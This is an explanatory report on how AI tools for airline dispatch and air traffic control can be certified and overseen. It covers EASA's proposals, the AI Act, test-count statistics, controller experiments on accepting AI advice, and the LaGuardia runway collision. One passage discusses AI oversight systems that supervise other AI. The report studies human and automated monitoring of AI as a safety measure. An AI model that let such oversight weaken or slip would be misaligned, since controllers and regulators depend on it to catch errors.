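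The developer must next verify that the model generalises, meaning that it also works on cases it did not see in training. A single average is poor evidence of this. Suppose storms affect 2% of flights, and the model makes a serious error on 20% of those but on only 0.1% of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.5%, which hides the high error rate in storms. The developer therefore has to test each important part of the domain separately. They also have to check that small changes in the inputs don't cause large changes in the prediction.

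How to show convincingly that an AI system is safe before it is used is still partly a research question. EASA oversaw MLEAP, a two-year project on methods for testing generalisation, data completeness and robustness. The partners were Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the project's final report.

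Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA's version is a W because it adds a second V for data and learning. Once the model is trained, engineers integrate it into the software that dispatchers will use. A model that worked on the developer's computer can still fail in service if, for example, the live feed gives times in a different time zone. Conventional methods suit integration because the surrounding software does have traceable requirements.

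Some risk remains after all this, because nobody can test every possible input. The airline can reduce it by limiting what the model can affect. The software could withhold a prediction when conditions are outside the operating domain, and airline policy could forbid dispatchers to load less than the usual storm fuel because of a low prediction. EASA distinguishes the explanation a dispatcher needs when making a decision from the deeper technical one that engineers and accident investigators need. Monitoring in service then has to show whether the assumptions still hold.

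### Optimisers, reinforcement learning and advanced automation

NPA 2025-07 covers supervised learning, in which the training examples include the right answer, and unsupervised learning, in which they don't. It leaves generative and hybrid AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The proposal therefore omits several techniques that operations centres are using or testing.

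The proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper fills much of the gap. In its June announcement, EASA (2026) said that the paper adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 (advanced automation) systems. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit logic or knowledge. Waller, an EASA representative, also includes search and optimisation methods in this category in the slide presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. On that definition, the optimisers that airlines use for crews and recovery are also AI.

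The evidence needed to show that an AI system is safe depends on the technique it uses. An optimiser may have no training data, so its developer has to show that the rules and costs in its model are correct and complete. A missing crew constraint does as much damage as a gap in the training data of a system that learns. For reinforcement learning, the developer must show that the simulated scenarios represent real traffic.

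For Level 3, mefby describes two forms of oversight. A person may supervise remotely and step in when the system raises an alert, or a separate oversight system may replace the human supervisor. The oversight system needs strong evidence of its own, especially if it was trained on the same data as the system it supervises.

Issue 03 would also let a developer claim credit for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board could then lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. There is a good case for this, since a holding model that prevents twenty low-fuel diversions a year and causes one has improved safety. But the developer would need to know both numbers, and can only estimate them before the system enters service.

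### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act, a general law from 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI, including for risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Most of these requirements do not apply directly to products covered by aviation safety law. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in such products under the amended text, which is reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

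Article 108 of the EU AI Act amends EU aviation law. Under the amendment, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 108*). The duty therefore falls on the people who write aviation rules, and airlines and manufacturers will follow the requirements as those rules set them out.

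Article 108 originally covered airworthiness, drones and air traffic management, but not airline operations. EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025), which record a discussion with member states, show that the agency was asking the Commission to extend it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, did so when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The legal guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* shows that it added the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation law. Two of these concern air operations, so future European rules on dispatch tools may have to reflect the AI Act, although the amending law presents the change as a technical correction.

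Under the amended Act, any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as service efficiency, is not. Software that assigns seats to rebooked passengers would normally be excluded, but a fuel-planning model could count as a safety component even if the airline bought it to save money.

The Omnibus also postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Neither date applies to a dispatch tool that only aviation law covers, though the first may apply to an AI system that manages staff.

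The dates of EASA's own proposals matter more for aviation. The agency had planned a binding "Part AI" but cancelled it in favour of detailed specifications, which it considers more flexible. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply the general specifications to each area of aviation, but EASA had not published it by September. The comment period for Issue 03 ended on 12 August.

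### The industry standard

Specifications of this kind usually rely on an industry standard for the technical detail. Here the standard is ED-324 (ARP6983 in SAE International's numbering), which a joint committee formed in 2019 is writing. The committee's August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and only up to level C for airborne systems and comparable levels for air traffic systems. A developer whose hazard assessment calls for a higher level cannot use it, which may exclude tools whose failure could lead directly to a collision. The draft does not cover human factors or information security.

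The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and in July a EUROCAE web page showed it as a draft. EUROCAE's list of planned documents gives June 2027 as the target date for a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

The standard covers aircraft systems and air traffic systems, so even after publication it will not cover a dispatch desk's holding model. An airline can borrow the methods, but it will have to agree with its regulator on what counts as enough evidence.

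### How many tests are enough?

The committee's presentation includes the remark that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A developer of a learned model has to state an acceptable failure rate and show that the true rate is lower.

Suppose the model fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

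(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, its developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can say that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one of them fails, the developer needs about 474,000 in total, with no other failures.

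An airline with 1,000 flights a day would collect 300,000 in ten months, but the formula requires independent trials, and flights on the same day share the same weather and often the same forecast. If a failure depends mainly on the day's forecast, ten months provide closer to 300 trials than 300,000, and the upper bound on the share of days with failures is about 1%. If storms occur on one day in fifty, those ten months include only six storm days. Even if all six pass without a failure, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% on storm days.

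Updating the model weakens the earlier safety evidence. The developer has to repeat the tests unless it can show that a small change affects only part of the domain.

### What simulation and shadow mode can add

Simulation can supply the missing storms. Replaying ten years of archived weather would raise the number of storm days from six to about seventy, which would bring the bound down to around 4%. A simulator can also combine a storm with a closed runway and a failed data feed, which an airline could not arrange with real flights. But 300,000 simulated successes show only that the model rarely fails in the simulator. If the simulator's storms all move at typical speeds, the model has not been tested on one that stops over the airport.

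Shadow mode means running the system on live data without letting its output affect the operation. It exposes problems that don't appear in clean archive data, such as late messages, missing fields and forecasts in an unexpected format. According to mefby, Issue 03 allows "shadow operations" as a source of real-world evidence. The holding model's output is fairly easy to check, because the airline later learns how long each flight held. A rerouting tool is harder to judge. If it recommended a northern route and the flight went south, nobody knows whether controllers would have accepted the northern one.

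Rare weather may not occur during a shadow trial, so a quiet summer can make a weak model look good. The trial also doesn't show how people will behave once they see the model's output. While the model runs in the background, dispatchers still load fuel for 30 minutes of holding, so a mistaken prediction of 10 minutes does no harm. Once they trust the model enough to load fuel for only 15 minutes, the same error can leave an aircraft short of fuel.

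Acting on the AI's advice can also affect the wider air traffic system. A route that is clear when one flight uses it in a simulation may be full when three airlines' tools recommend it in the same ten minutes. A sensible next step after shadow mode is therefore limited use, in which a few dispatchers see the advice while the airline keeps its existing fuel margins and monitors whether the advice changes their decisions.

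### Screening the output with simple rules

Some of the evidence for safety can come from a rule-based checker, a program much simpler than the AI model. It compares each plan the model proposes with fixed limits before anyone acts on the plan. It might reject a crew assignment that exceeds the duty limit, or a fuel figure below the minimum that a conventional program has calculated. Engineers can assure the checker with traditional methods because every line of its code traces to a rule.

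The saving can be large. A harmful plan gets through only if the model makes a dangerous error and the checker then misses it:

P(harm) = P(error) × P(miss, given an error)

If the model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 plans and the checker misses one such error in 100, a harmful plan gets through once in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, showing the model's error rate takes about 3,000 trials with no dangerous errors, and showing the checker's miss rate takes about 300 faulty plans, all of which it must catch. That makes 3,300 tests, compared with 300,000 to test the combined system directly, though two separate 95% bounds guarantee only 90% confidence in the product.

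This works only if the faulty plans in the test resemble the errors the model really makes and the rule captures the whole danger. The checker must also be independent of the model, as a dispatcher's check would be. If the checker relies on the same outdated forecast as the model, the figure of 1 in 100 is meaningless. There must also be a safe fallback when a plan is rejected. A checker that rejects most plans during a storm leaves dispatchers with a lot of manual work when they are busiest.

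This approach works well for crew duty limits because the law defines them in numbers. It is poorly suited to holding predictions, since no rule gives the right answer in advance and the checker can only reject absurd values. Omissions are also difficult to catch because the checker can only examine alerts that the model has raised.

Werner and colleagues mention a strong form of the idea from on-board collision avoidance, where engineers want to use neural networks to compress a very large table of precalculated advice. The compression introduces errors, but a hybrid design called Safety Net saves memory and still guarantees the correct values. It can do so because the original table contains the right answer for every entry, but no such table exists for rerouting aircraft around storms.

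### Objections and EASA's replies

Cost is the most common complaint from industry. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports warnings that compliance may require significant investment, especially from companies with limited resources, but gives no figures. EASA replies that its requirements increase with risk, so low-risk applications can advance more quickly. That helps an airline with a tool for sorting passenger messages, but it helps less with a holding model, because a supplier's evidence from Frankfurt doesn't cover Newark and a small airline has fewer flights to gather its own evidence from.

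Some national authorities doubt that they can keep up. At the November 2025 meeting, Spain raised the effect on its workforce and the need to train inspectors. EASA answered that the current focus was on design, not national authorities, but that later extensions might require training. The Omnibus has since widened the scope to air operations, where national authorities oversee most airlines, so Spain's concern now matters more. Cyprus warned that the rules might be out of date by 2027. EASA said it was trying to speed up the process and was already issuing special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design that existing rules do not cover.

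Europe's pilots' association, the ECA, argues in Halldale that AI systems in safety-critical roles must meet the same standards as any other system, and that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can follow, are unsuitable. EASA agrees if "the same standards" means the same level of safety, but no neural network could pass the same process, because the traditional process depends on tracing. EASA would accept a model that people cannot fully follow if its developer has limited where it operates, tested it there and given users enough explanation to intervene. It also points out that its first proposal caps how critical an AI function may be.

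Large language models fit the method worst. An airline that buys one generally cannot inspect the training data, let alone show that it represents airline operations. The input can be any text, which makes an operating domain hard to define. The supplier may replace the model with a new version every few months.

EASA has partly deferred the question for generative AI, which NPA 2025-07 leaves out. Issue 03 does cover language models and, according to mefby, would allow ready-made ones under strict limits on criticality and after careful evaluation of their performance. Airlines are already exploring uses for language models. At an EASA event in 2025, Lufthansa Group presented its work on a troubleshooting assistant built on one.

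For a tool that summarises notices, an airline could define the task narrowly and count omissions. If the tool summarised 3,000 independent past briefings without leaving out a runway closure, the omission rate would be below about 1 in 1,000. A large airline might still see an omission every day or two at that rate. The airline could accept this if a conventional program also copied every runway closure, word for word, to the top of the dispatcher's screen.

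## Can people catch the AI's mistakes?

Most rules for AI in aviation rely on a person to read the AI's advice and reject it when it is wrong. The safety this adds depends on how much of the wrong advice the person notices.

Suppose a rerouting tool makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 1% of them are wrong. If dispatchers catch 70% of the ten wrong ones, three reach the captain. If they catch only 40%, six do, even though the software is the same.

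The catch rate may also fall as the software improves. If the supplier halves the error rate to 0.5%, but dispatchers who now see fewer mistakes relax and catch 40% of them instead of 70%, errors still get through at the same 0.3% rate and the airline is no safer. A storm can raise the error rate and lower the catch rate at once. If errors become ten times as common while the catch rate drops from 70% to 40%, twenty times as many errors get through.

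These percentages are illustrative, and an airline would have to measure its own. But decades of psychological research on why people miss the errors of automated systems give little reason to assume a high catch rate.

### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. It can lead a dispatcher to overlook a problem because the tool raised no alert, or to accept a wrong route even though the weather radar on the next screen contradicts it. Complacency is a related problem in which people stop monitoring a system closely because it usually works.

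Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both largely through attention. Complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A dispatcher following fifteen flights while the phone rings will look least closely at whatever the software seems to be handling. This is partly sensible, since checking a tool that is right 99 times in 100 usually turns up nothing. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either, so telling staff in the manual to stay alert is a weak safeguard.

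People who watch software do a task also tend to lose track of the situation, or fall "out of the loop" as researchers put it, because they no longer gather the facts themselves. A dispatcher who chose a route knows why it passes north of the storm, but one who only accepted it has to work this out if the route becomes unusable. Pham, Ali and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems* that any plan for handing control back to a controller must account for the controller's need to rebuild situational awareness first. Their paper proposes a design and doesn't measure how long this takes.

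A dispatcher who accepts an AI's routes for two years gets little practice in building them, and may gradually become worse at recognising a bad one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a central dilemma, because using AI can erode the expertise that people need to oversee it. Its evidence includes an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. Such a study cannot rule out other causes of skill loss, and nobody knows how closely a dispatcher's skills would follow the same pattern.

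### More automation, harder recovery

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It divided the work into four stages, which were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It ranked a system as more automated if the software took over a later stage or did more within a stage.

More automation generally helped performance while the automation worked, with an average correlation of 0.51 across the experiments, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average correlation was −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, and −0.29 for situational awareness. Workload also tended to fall with more automation, but less clearly.

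The harm was most likely when the software moved from analysing information to choosing an action. For the rerouting tool, that is the step from displaying storms and routes to recommending a route. On the European scale, the dispatcher has full authority both before and after that step, but the dispatcher's awareness may decline after it.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data from such experiments can predict performance in a complex workplace like a real control room, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. They consider the meta-analysis's selection criteria reasonable, but would rather derive design principles from research in such workplaces.

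The figure for performance after a failure (−0.34) comes from complete breakdowns, after which people had to take over. A breakdown such as a blank screen is hard to miss, but a plausible wrong route looks just like a good one. The figure is therefore better evidence about how well people take over than about how well they catch errors. The loss of situational awareness matters for both.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

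The European research project MUFASA tested whether air traffic controllers would accept advice more readily if it resembled their own way of working. Their task was to resolve conflicts, situations where two aircraft will come too close unless at least one changes path.

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the main experiment, in which 16 experienced controllers worked in a simulator. Each solved the same conflict four times without realising it was the same one. The researchers recorded the solutions and later presented them as advice from an automated system. Sometimes a controller received his or her own earlier solution, and sometimes a colleague's, which was different but also safe.

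Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they still rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own work (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* looked for the reason in a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers. When the same conflict came up four times, seven controllers always turned the aircraft they had chosen behind the other one, four always turned it in front, and three did each twice. They were less consistent in which aircraft they chose and which direction they turned it. A replay of what a controller did on one occasion could therefore differ from what the same controller wanted on the next.

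The researchers also tested whether controllers simply distrusted machines. They told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a human controller and some from automation. The five accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations, so the label made no visible difference, though the sample was too small to prove much. Two participants said they had accepted advice they did not agree with, one because he or she "had no reason to distrust" it. The nine trainees were more selective. They accepted 14 of 18 recommendations in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

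All of this advice was meant to be sound, and in the follow-up the researchers told participants that every recommendation would solve the conflict. The experiments therefore measured how often controllers accept sound advice, and cannot show how often they catch unsound advice. Controllers still rejected some of it. They accepted 76% of the replays in MUFASA, and the experienced controllers in the follow-up accepted 95% of the recommendations.

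Unnecessary refusals also make the useful ones harder to find. If dispatchers refused sound routes as often as the MUFASA controllers refused their own solutions, they would refuse about 236 of the 990 good recommendations each day, along with seven of the ten bad ones. Only about 3% of their refusals would catch a real mistake. Most of the others would do no harm, because another safe route usually exists, but each would take time. A manager who saw these figures might well press staff to refuse less, which could lower the catch rate.

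Westin warns that making the advice resemble the user's own style can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how reliable the system is. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that such advice can also reproduce the user's errors. If a controller habitually leaves too little room for a fast aircraft, a tool that has learned the habit will recommend the same thing, and that controller is the least likely to object.

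### What explanations changed

The later MAHALO project replaced the replays with machine learning. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the experiment, which involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a new heading whenever two aircraft were in conflict.

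There were three kinds of advice. The researchers built personal advice from patterns they found in each controller's earlier solutions, because there were too few recordings to train a reliable model for each person. Group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions. The third kind came from an optimiser that used reinforcement learning to keep aircraft separated with the smallest detour, regardless of controllers' preferences.

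The amount of explanation also varied. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the proposed heading. The next level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The highest level added text that included how far apart the two aircraft would pass.

In one of the Swedish scenarios, controllers agreed more with the personal and group advice than with the optimiser's, but in one of the Italian scenarios they preferred the optimiser's. This is probably because the optimiser aimed for a passing distance of about 7 nautical miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden, and controllers generally responded better when its target was close to the distance they normally used. The Italian controllers also rated the optimiser's advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was, which suggests that the personal models had captured their preferences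 badly. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an EU summary of the project, reports that controllers were more open to systems that matched their preferred solutions. That is a fair reading as long as the system has identified those preferences correctly.

More explanation did not raise acceptance overall, and in some cases lowered it. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual distance was close to the optimiser's typically left its target unchanged. The others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. Once the text stated the target, they could see that it differed from what they wanted. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help users make an informed decision, which may not make them agree more.

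This is a good result for anyone who wants people to use their own judgement, but the controllers were correcting a matter of preference. The experiment did not include deliberately unsafe advice, so it doesn't show whether explanations help people find errors. Slides hosted by NASA propose transparency as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing the problems when it fails, and describe this as a possible "free lunch". But transparency may have at least one drawback, because a well-designed explanation can hide an error by making the advice more convincing.

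Researchers have studied dispatchers less than air traffic controllers, so the controller experiments are the closest evidence for how dispatchers would handle AI advice. They suggest that an airline should not assume its dispatchers will reliably reject bad advice or accept good advice.

### Is there time to refuse?

A controller who notices an error still needs time to act on it. Designers can easily underestimate that time if they consider only cases where the controller agrees with the advice.

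The MUFASA follow-up gives a rough idea of the decision time. When trainees received advice in a colleague's style, they took a median of 10.2 seconds to respond with a simpler display and 13.3 seconds with a more detailed one. The simulated traffic moved at twice its real speed, so these figures may not carry over exactly. They also cover only the time until the trainee clicked "accept" or "reject". In real traffic, the controller usually still has to speak to the pilot, and the aircraft has to turn.

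In that simulator, the first warning appeared 60 seconds before a loss of separation. The table applies the same warning time to real traffic. The 13-second figure comes from the experiment, and the other times are assumptions.

| Step | Accepting the advice | Refusing it and replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the warning | 5 s | 5 s |
| Understand the advice and decide on it | 13 s | 13 s |
| Work out another solution | – | 20 s |
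| Instruct the pilot and hear the reply | 10 s | 10 s |
| Crew responds and the aircraft turns far enough | 20 s | 20 s |
| Total | 48 s | 68 s |

On these figures, the controller has time to accept the advice but not to refuse it. The written procedure may give the controller full authority, but using it to refuse would lead to the loss of separation that the advice was supposed to prevent. A sensible controller would therefore accept almost any advice that looked plausible. Even the 12 seconds to spare in the first column are unreliable, because half of all responses take longer than the median, and a controller who hasn't been following the traffic must first work out what the aircraft are doing.

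A designer should therefore base the time budget on how long a refusal takes. Earlier advice would help, but it would also cause more false alarms. A five-minute look-ahead leaves 300 seconds, enough for the 68-second refusal and a second attempt if the first fails.

### Oversight by more than one person

*Keeping an Eye on AI* offers a framework for deciding who should check what. It grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary to reduce its risks. They consider oversight effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

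To monitor an AI effectively, people must have the right information, notice the relevant signs in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they must be able to act, and a suitable action must be available at that moment. These requirements overlap with the six conditions of controllability, but they separate noticing a sign from understanding it, which is useful after an error. A clearer display may help if a dispatcher never saw that a forecast was old, but the airline has a training problem if the dispatcher saw its age and thought it didn't matter.

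The framework also divides oversight by timescale, and air traffic control is one of its four worked examples. Controllers check the AI's predictions and recommendations in real time. They can accept the advice, modify it, override it or ask someone else to verify it. Supervisors watch the workload across several sectors, and can split a busy sector or disable a faulty tool. Over weeks and months, experienced controllers, engineers and developers study records of accepted and rejected advice to find recurring errors. Compliance staff check the system against the regulations and may suspend it.

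Slower oversight can find errors that nobody could see in real time. If a tool underestimates headwinds by 3%, each flight's prediction looks reasonable, but comparing 10,000 predictions with the actual flights will reveal the bias. However, this protects only later flights.

The air traffic example lists heavy workload and unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor as ways real-time oversight can fail. It gives no data for its claim that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control. The claim may be true of today's tools, which controllers have had years to adapt to, but the 68-second refusal shows how a new tool could change that. Gaube and colleagues tested whether their template was practical in the four fields, but not whether organisations that use it catch more errors. The exercise did reveal that each of the two official overseers in their hiring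 example might leave the check to the other, as a controller and a supervisor also could.

### Which remedies have evidence?

Regularly giving the task back to the person has the most direct support. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as an established way to prevent complacency, and its computer model of human performance reproduces the effect. An airline could have dispatchers plan one flight in ten without the tool. This should also slow their loss of skill, though how much practice they need is unknown. Some of these flights would have to be difficult, since planning a clear-weather flight by hand does little to prepare a dispatcher for a storm. The airline could use simulated storms for the hardest cases.

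Workload limits have good indirect support, because complacency appears when tasks compete for attention. The research doesn't give a number for an airline to copy, but an airline could find one by giving dispatchers 10, 20 and 30 proposals an hour in a simulator, with known errors among them. It would then set the limit below the rate at which dispatchers start to catch a smaller share of the errors, and that limit must still hold on a storm day.

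The most practical way to measure the catch rate is for trainers to insert mistakes, known as seeded errors, into an exercise, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If dispatchers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. Even in a large test, the measured rate will probably be too high, because people who expect errors in an exercise look harder than they do on an ordinary shift. It is less certain that encountering seeded errors makes people better at catching real ones. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training does not prevent automation bias, which is a reason to repeat the test some months later without announcing its purpose.

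Asking people for their own plan before showing them the AI's may help, since it keeps them involved and gives them something to compare the advice with. However, neither MUFASA nor MAHALO tested this, and the rejected replays show that people may disagree with a good solution, even their own. Planning independently also adds time to every decision, which rules it out for urgent conflicts. It suits decisions that are few, serious and easy to compare, such as how much extra fuel to carry. A dispatcher could enter a figure before seeing the tool's, and the software could prompt a second look if the tool's figure was much lower.

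## Can AI improve situational awareness without misleading its users?

Dispatchers and controllers check a tool's recommendation against what they know about the situation. Much of that knowledge also comes from software, which combines data from many sources into a map, an alert or a summary. If that information is wrong, their own plan will probably be wrong too, and comparing it with the tool's plan may not reveal the problem.

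In an airport control tower, the software starts with data on where objects are. Surface radar detects anything that reflects its signal but cannot identify it. A transponder, a radio unit on an aircraft or vehicle, transmits its identity, and ground receivers can calculate the unit's position by comparing when the signal reached each of them. Some units also broadcast their own position, a method called ADS-B. A neural network can detect aircraft, trucks and people in camera images.

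The software then works out which reports belong to the same object and joins them into a track, with a position, speed and direction. It projects each track forward and gives an alert if two are about to meet on a runway. Speech recognition can add what the controller has told each pilot or driver to do. An airline's operations control centre builds its picture in a similar way over a longer period, combining aircraft positions with weather and airport data to predict delays.

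If a vehicle is never tracked, the software cannot predict a conflict with it, and the controller's screen looks the same as it would if there were no conflict.

### The LaGuardia collision

On 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway. Both pilots died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published a detailed timeline a month later in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026). The report does not name a probable cause.

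The truck was leading seven emergency vehicles to another aircraft. Two controllers were on duty in the tower. One was coordinating the emergency, so the other was giving radio instructions to both runway and ground traffic.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:35:07 | The controller clears the jet to land |
| 11:36:51 | Red warning lights come on at the runway entrance |
| 11:37:04 | The controller clears the trucks to cross, with the jet about 130 feet above the ground |
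| 11:37:07 | The lead truck confirms and starts to move |
| 11:37:12 | The controller tells it to stop |
| 11:37:17 | The jet touches down; the truck has passed the line where vehicles wait |
| 11:37:20 | The controller repeats the order, with the truck about 100 feet from the runway |
| 11:37:24 (approximate) | The jet hits the truck |

LaGuardia's surveillance system, ASDE-X, combines radar and transponder data and is meant to warn controllers of a likely collision. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, and they were so close together that their radar signals kept merging and separating. The software therefore could not form reliable tracks, so it could not predict a conflict between the truck and the jet and gave no alert.

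The display was also wrong. At the time of the accident, it showed two targets near where the vehicles had been waiting, instead of seven. *NTSB*, a report on the investigators' early findings in the trade magazine Firehouse, adds that a replay showed no vehicle crossing the runway. The display would have falsely reassured a controller who checked it for the truck.

The FAA knew about this weakness. According to FOD News, it had recommended in May 2025 that airports with ASDE-X fit transmitters to their vehicles, but had not required it.

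The red lights at the runway entrance did work, because ASDE-X, which also controls them, needs only the track of the approaching aircraft to switch them on. They came on 13 seconds before the controller cleared the trucks to cross and stayed red until the lead truck had almost reached the runway. The crew therefore had a red light and a spoken clearance that contradicted it. The truck also carried a tablet that could warn the crew that they were approaching a runway, but not of an impending collision.

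### Would AI cameras have helped?

In *LaGuardia Crash Bolsters Case for Using AI in Air Control Towers* (Whitley, Lee and Philip, 2026), former FAA official Michael McCormick says AI cameras "could have helped" prevent this type of accident because they can follow a vehicle that has no transponder. His view is plausible as far as detection goes. Although it was dark and raining lightly, visibility was 7 miles at the last observation before the accident, so cameras might well have shown a truck moving towards the runway. However, vehicles in a line can hide one another.

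Timing is a bigger problem. The truck had been moving for five seconds when the controller told it to stop. A camera system that gave an alert only when the truck passed the waiting line would have done so several seconds after that order. An alert based on the truck's first movement could have come up to five seconds before the order, but the controller would still have had to stop the truck by radio.

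That step also went wrong. When the controller first said to stop, the truck was about 400 feet from the runway and moving at roughly 10 knots, so it had room to stop, but it kept accelerating. One of its crew remembered hearing "stop stop stop" without knowing who the order was for. A direct warning in the truck might have solved this problem, but better situational awareness in the tower would not have.

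Software could have been more useful before the truck moved. ASDE-X was already tracking the jet and had turned the lights red. A program that recognised the spoken clearance and compared it with the lights could have warned the controller despite the gap in the vehicle data, because it would not have needed any vehicle's position. Recognising the truck's request to cross would have given it a few more seconds. Nobody has shown that such a program would have prevented this accident.

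NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said more work was needed to determine whether an alert could have prevented the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Staffing may also matter. ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) reports that two controllers had gone home early that night, although the NTSB considers two people in the tower consistent with the normal schedule for that shift. So far, the evidence supports a narrower claim than McCormick's. Cameras would probably have improved situational awareness, but they may not have prevented the collision.

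Transponders are a simpler way to fill the same gap. In May 2026, the FAA (2026) announced $16.5 million to equip about 1,900 of its own vehicles, or roughly $8,700 each. Controllers' screens will show these vehicles by name, while vehicles without the equipment appear only as blue diamonds. However, airports usually own their fire trucks, and the FAA has only encouraged airports to equip their vehicles. Cameras would still be useful for detecting people, debris, and vehicles without a working transponder.

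### What AI tower systems have shown

Hong Kong's airport already uses one of the best-known AI tower systems. In a training simulation that Whitley and colleagues watched there, the software labelled a barely visible vehicle near the runway and warned the controller well before a landing jet reached it.

ICAO's *Implementation of Digital Tower Facilities at Hong Kong International Airport* (2023), a paper that Hong Kong presented at a regional meeting, describes about 180 cameras whose images carry labels for aircraft and vehicles. The information in those labels comes from other air traffic systems, so a truck missing from those systems might be visible on the video but have no label.

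Yiu, an executive at the airport authority, describes a network of more than 240 cameras with AI alerts for conflicts and intrusions. The network's runway alert was still under evaluation in 2023. Slides from the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department describe a separate system that gives runway alarms using radar and transponder data. Using both systems is sensible because one may detect what the other misses. But none of these accounts gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so they do not show how much safer the cameras have made the airport.

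Developers in mainland China have built a cheaper camera system for small and medium-sized airports. ICAO's *Runway Safety Warning System Based on Sensor Network and Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2023) reports that the system's models detected and tracked objects with about 95% accuracy in experiments, but lists low accuracy in some weather as a disadvantage of this kind of surveillance.

*AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025), from the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes a simulator that combines radio calls, camera images and ADS-B data. The researchers used it to measure how quickly an AI assistant could warn of conflicts in which two aircraft needed the same runway, for example because a pilot had misheard a clearance. They ran each type of conflict ten times, varying the visibility and radio noise.

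The first warning came an average of 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. Image processing took 0.4 seconds and speech recognition took 5.9. If a similar system had started from the clearance at LaGuardia, its warning would have arrived at about 11:37:12, just as the controller was telling the truck to stop.

This is only a rough comparison. The simulator includes vehicles on the runway, but the published results do not cover them. Garib and colleagues did not optimise the assistant for speed or test it with controllers or pilots. Still, the delay shows why an alert needs a time limit as well as an accuracy target. The cameras typically first detected an object at about 125 metres, which a jet landing at 133 knots covers in less than two seconds.

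AIRHILT also illustrates how missing data can weaken a warning. If none of its main alert rules applies, the assistant calculates a score from 0 to 1:

S = 0.50 × vision + 0.35 × speech + 0.15 × context

A score of 0.75 produces a caution, and a score of 0.50 produces a milder advisory. If the cameras fail and the software records their evidence as zero, the score cannot exceed 0.50, however dangerous the situation is. The software should therefore treat "the camera shows an empty runway" and "there is no camera image" as different inputs.

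### Most alerts can be false even when the detector is good

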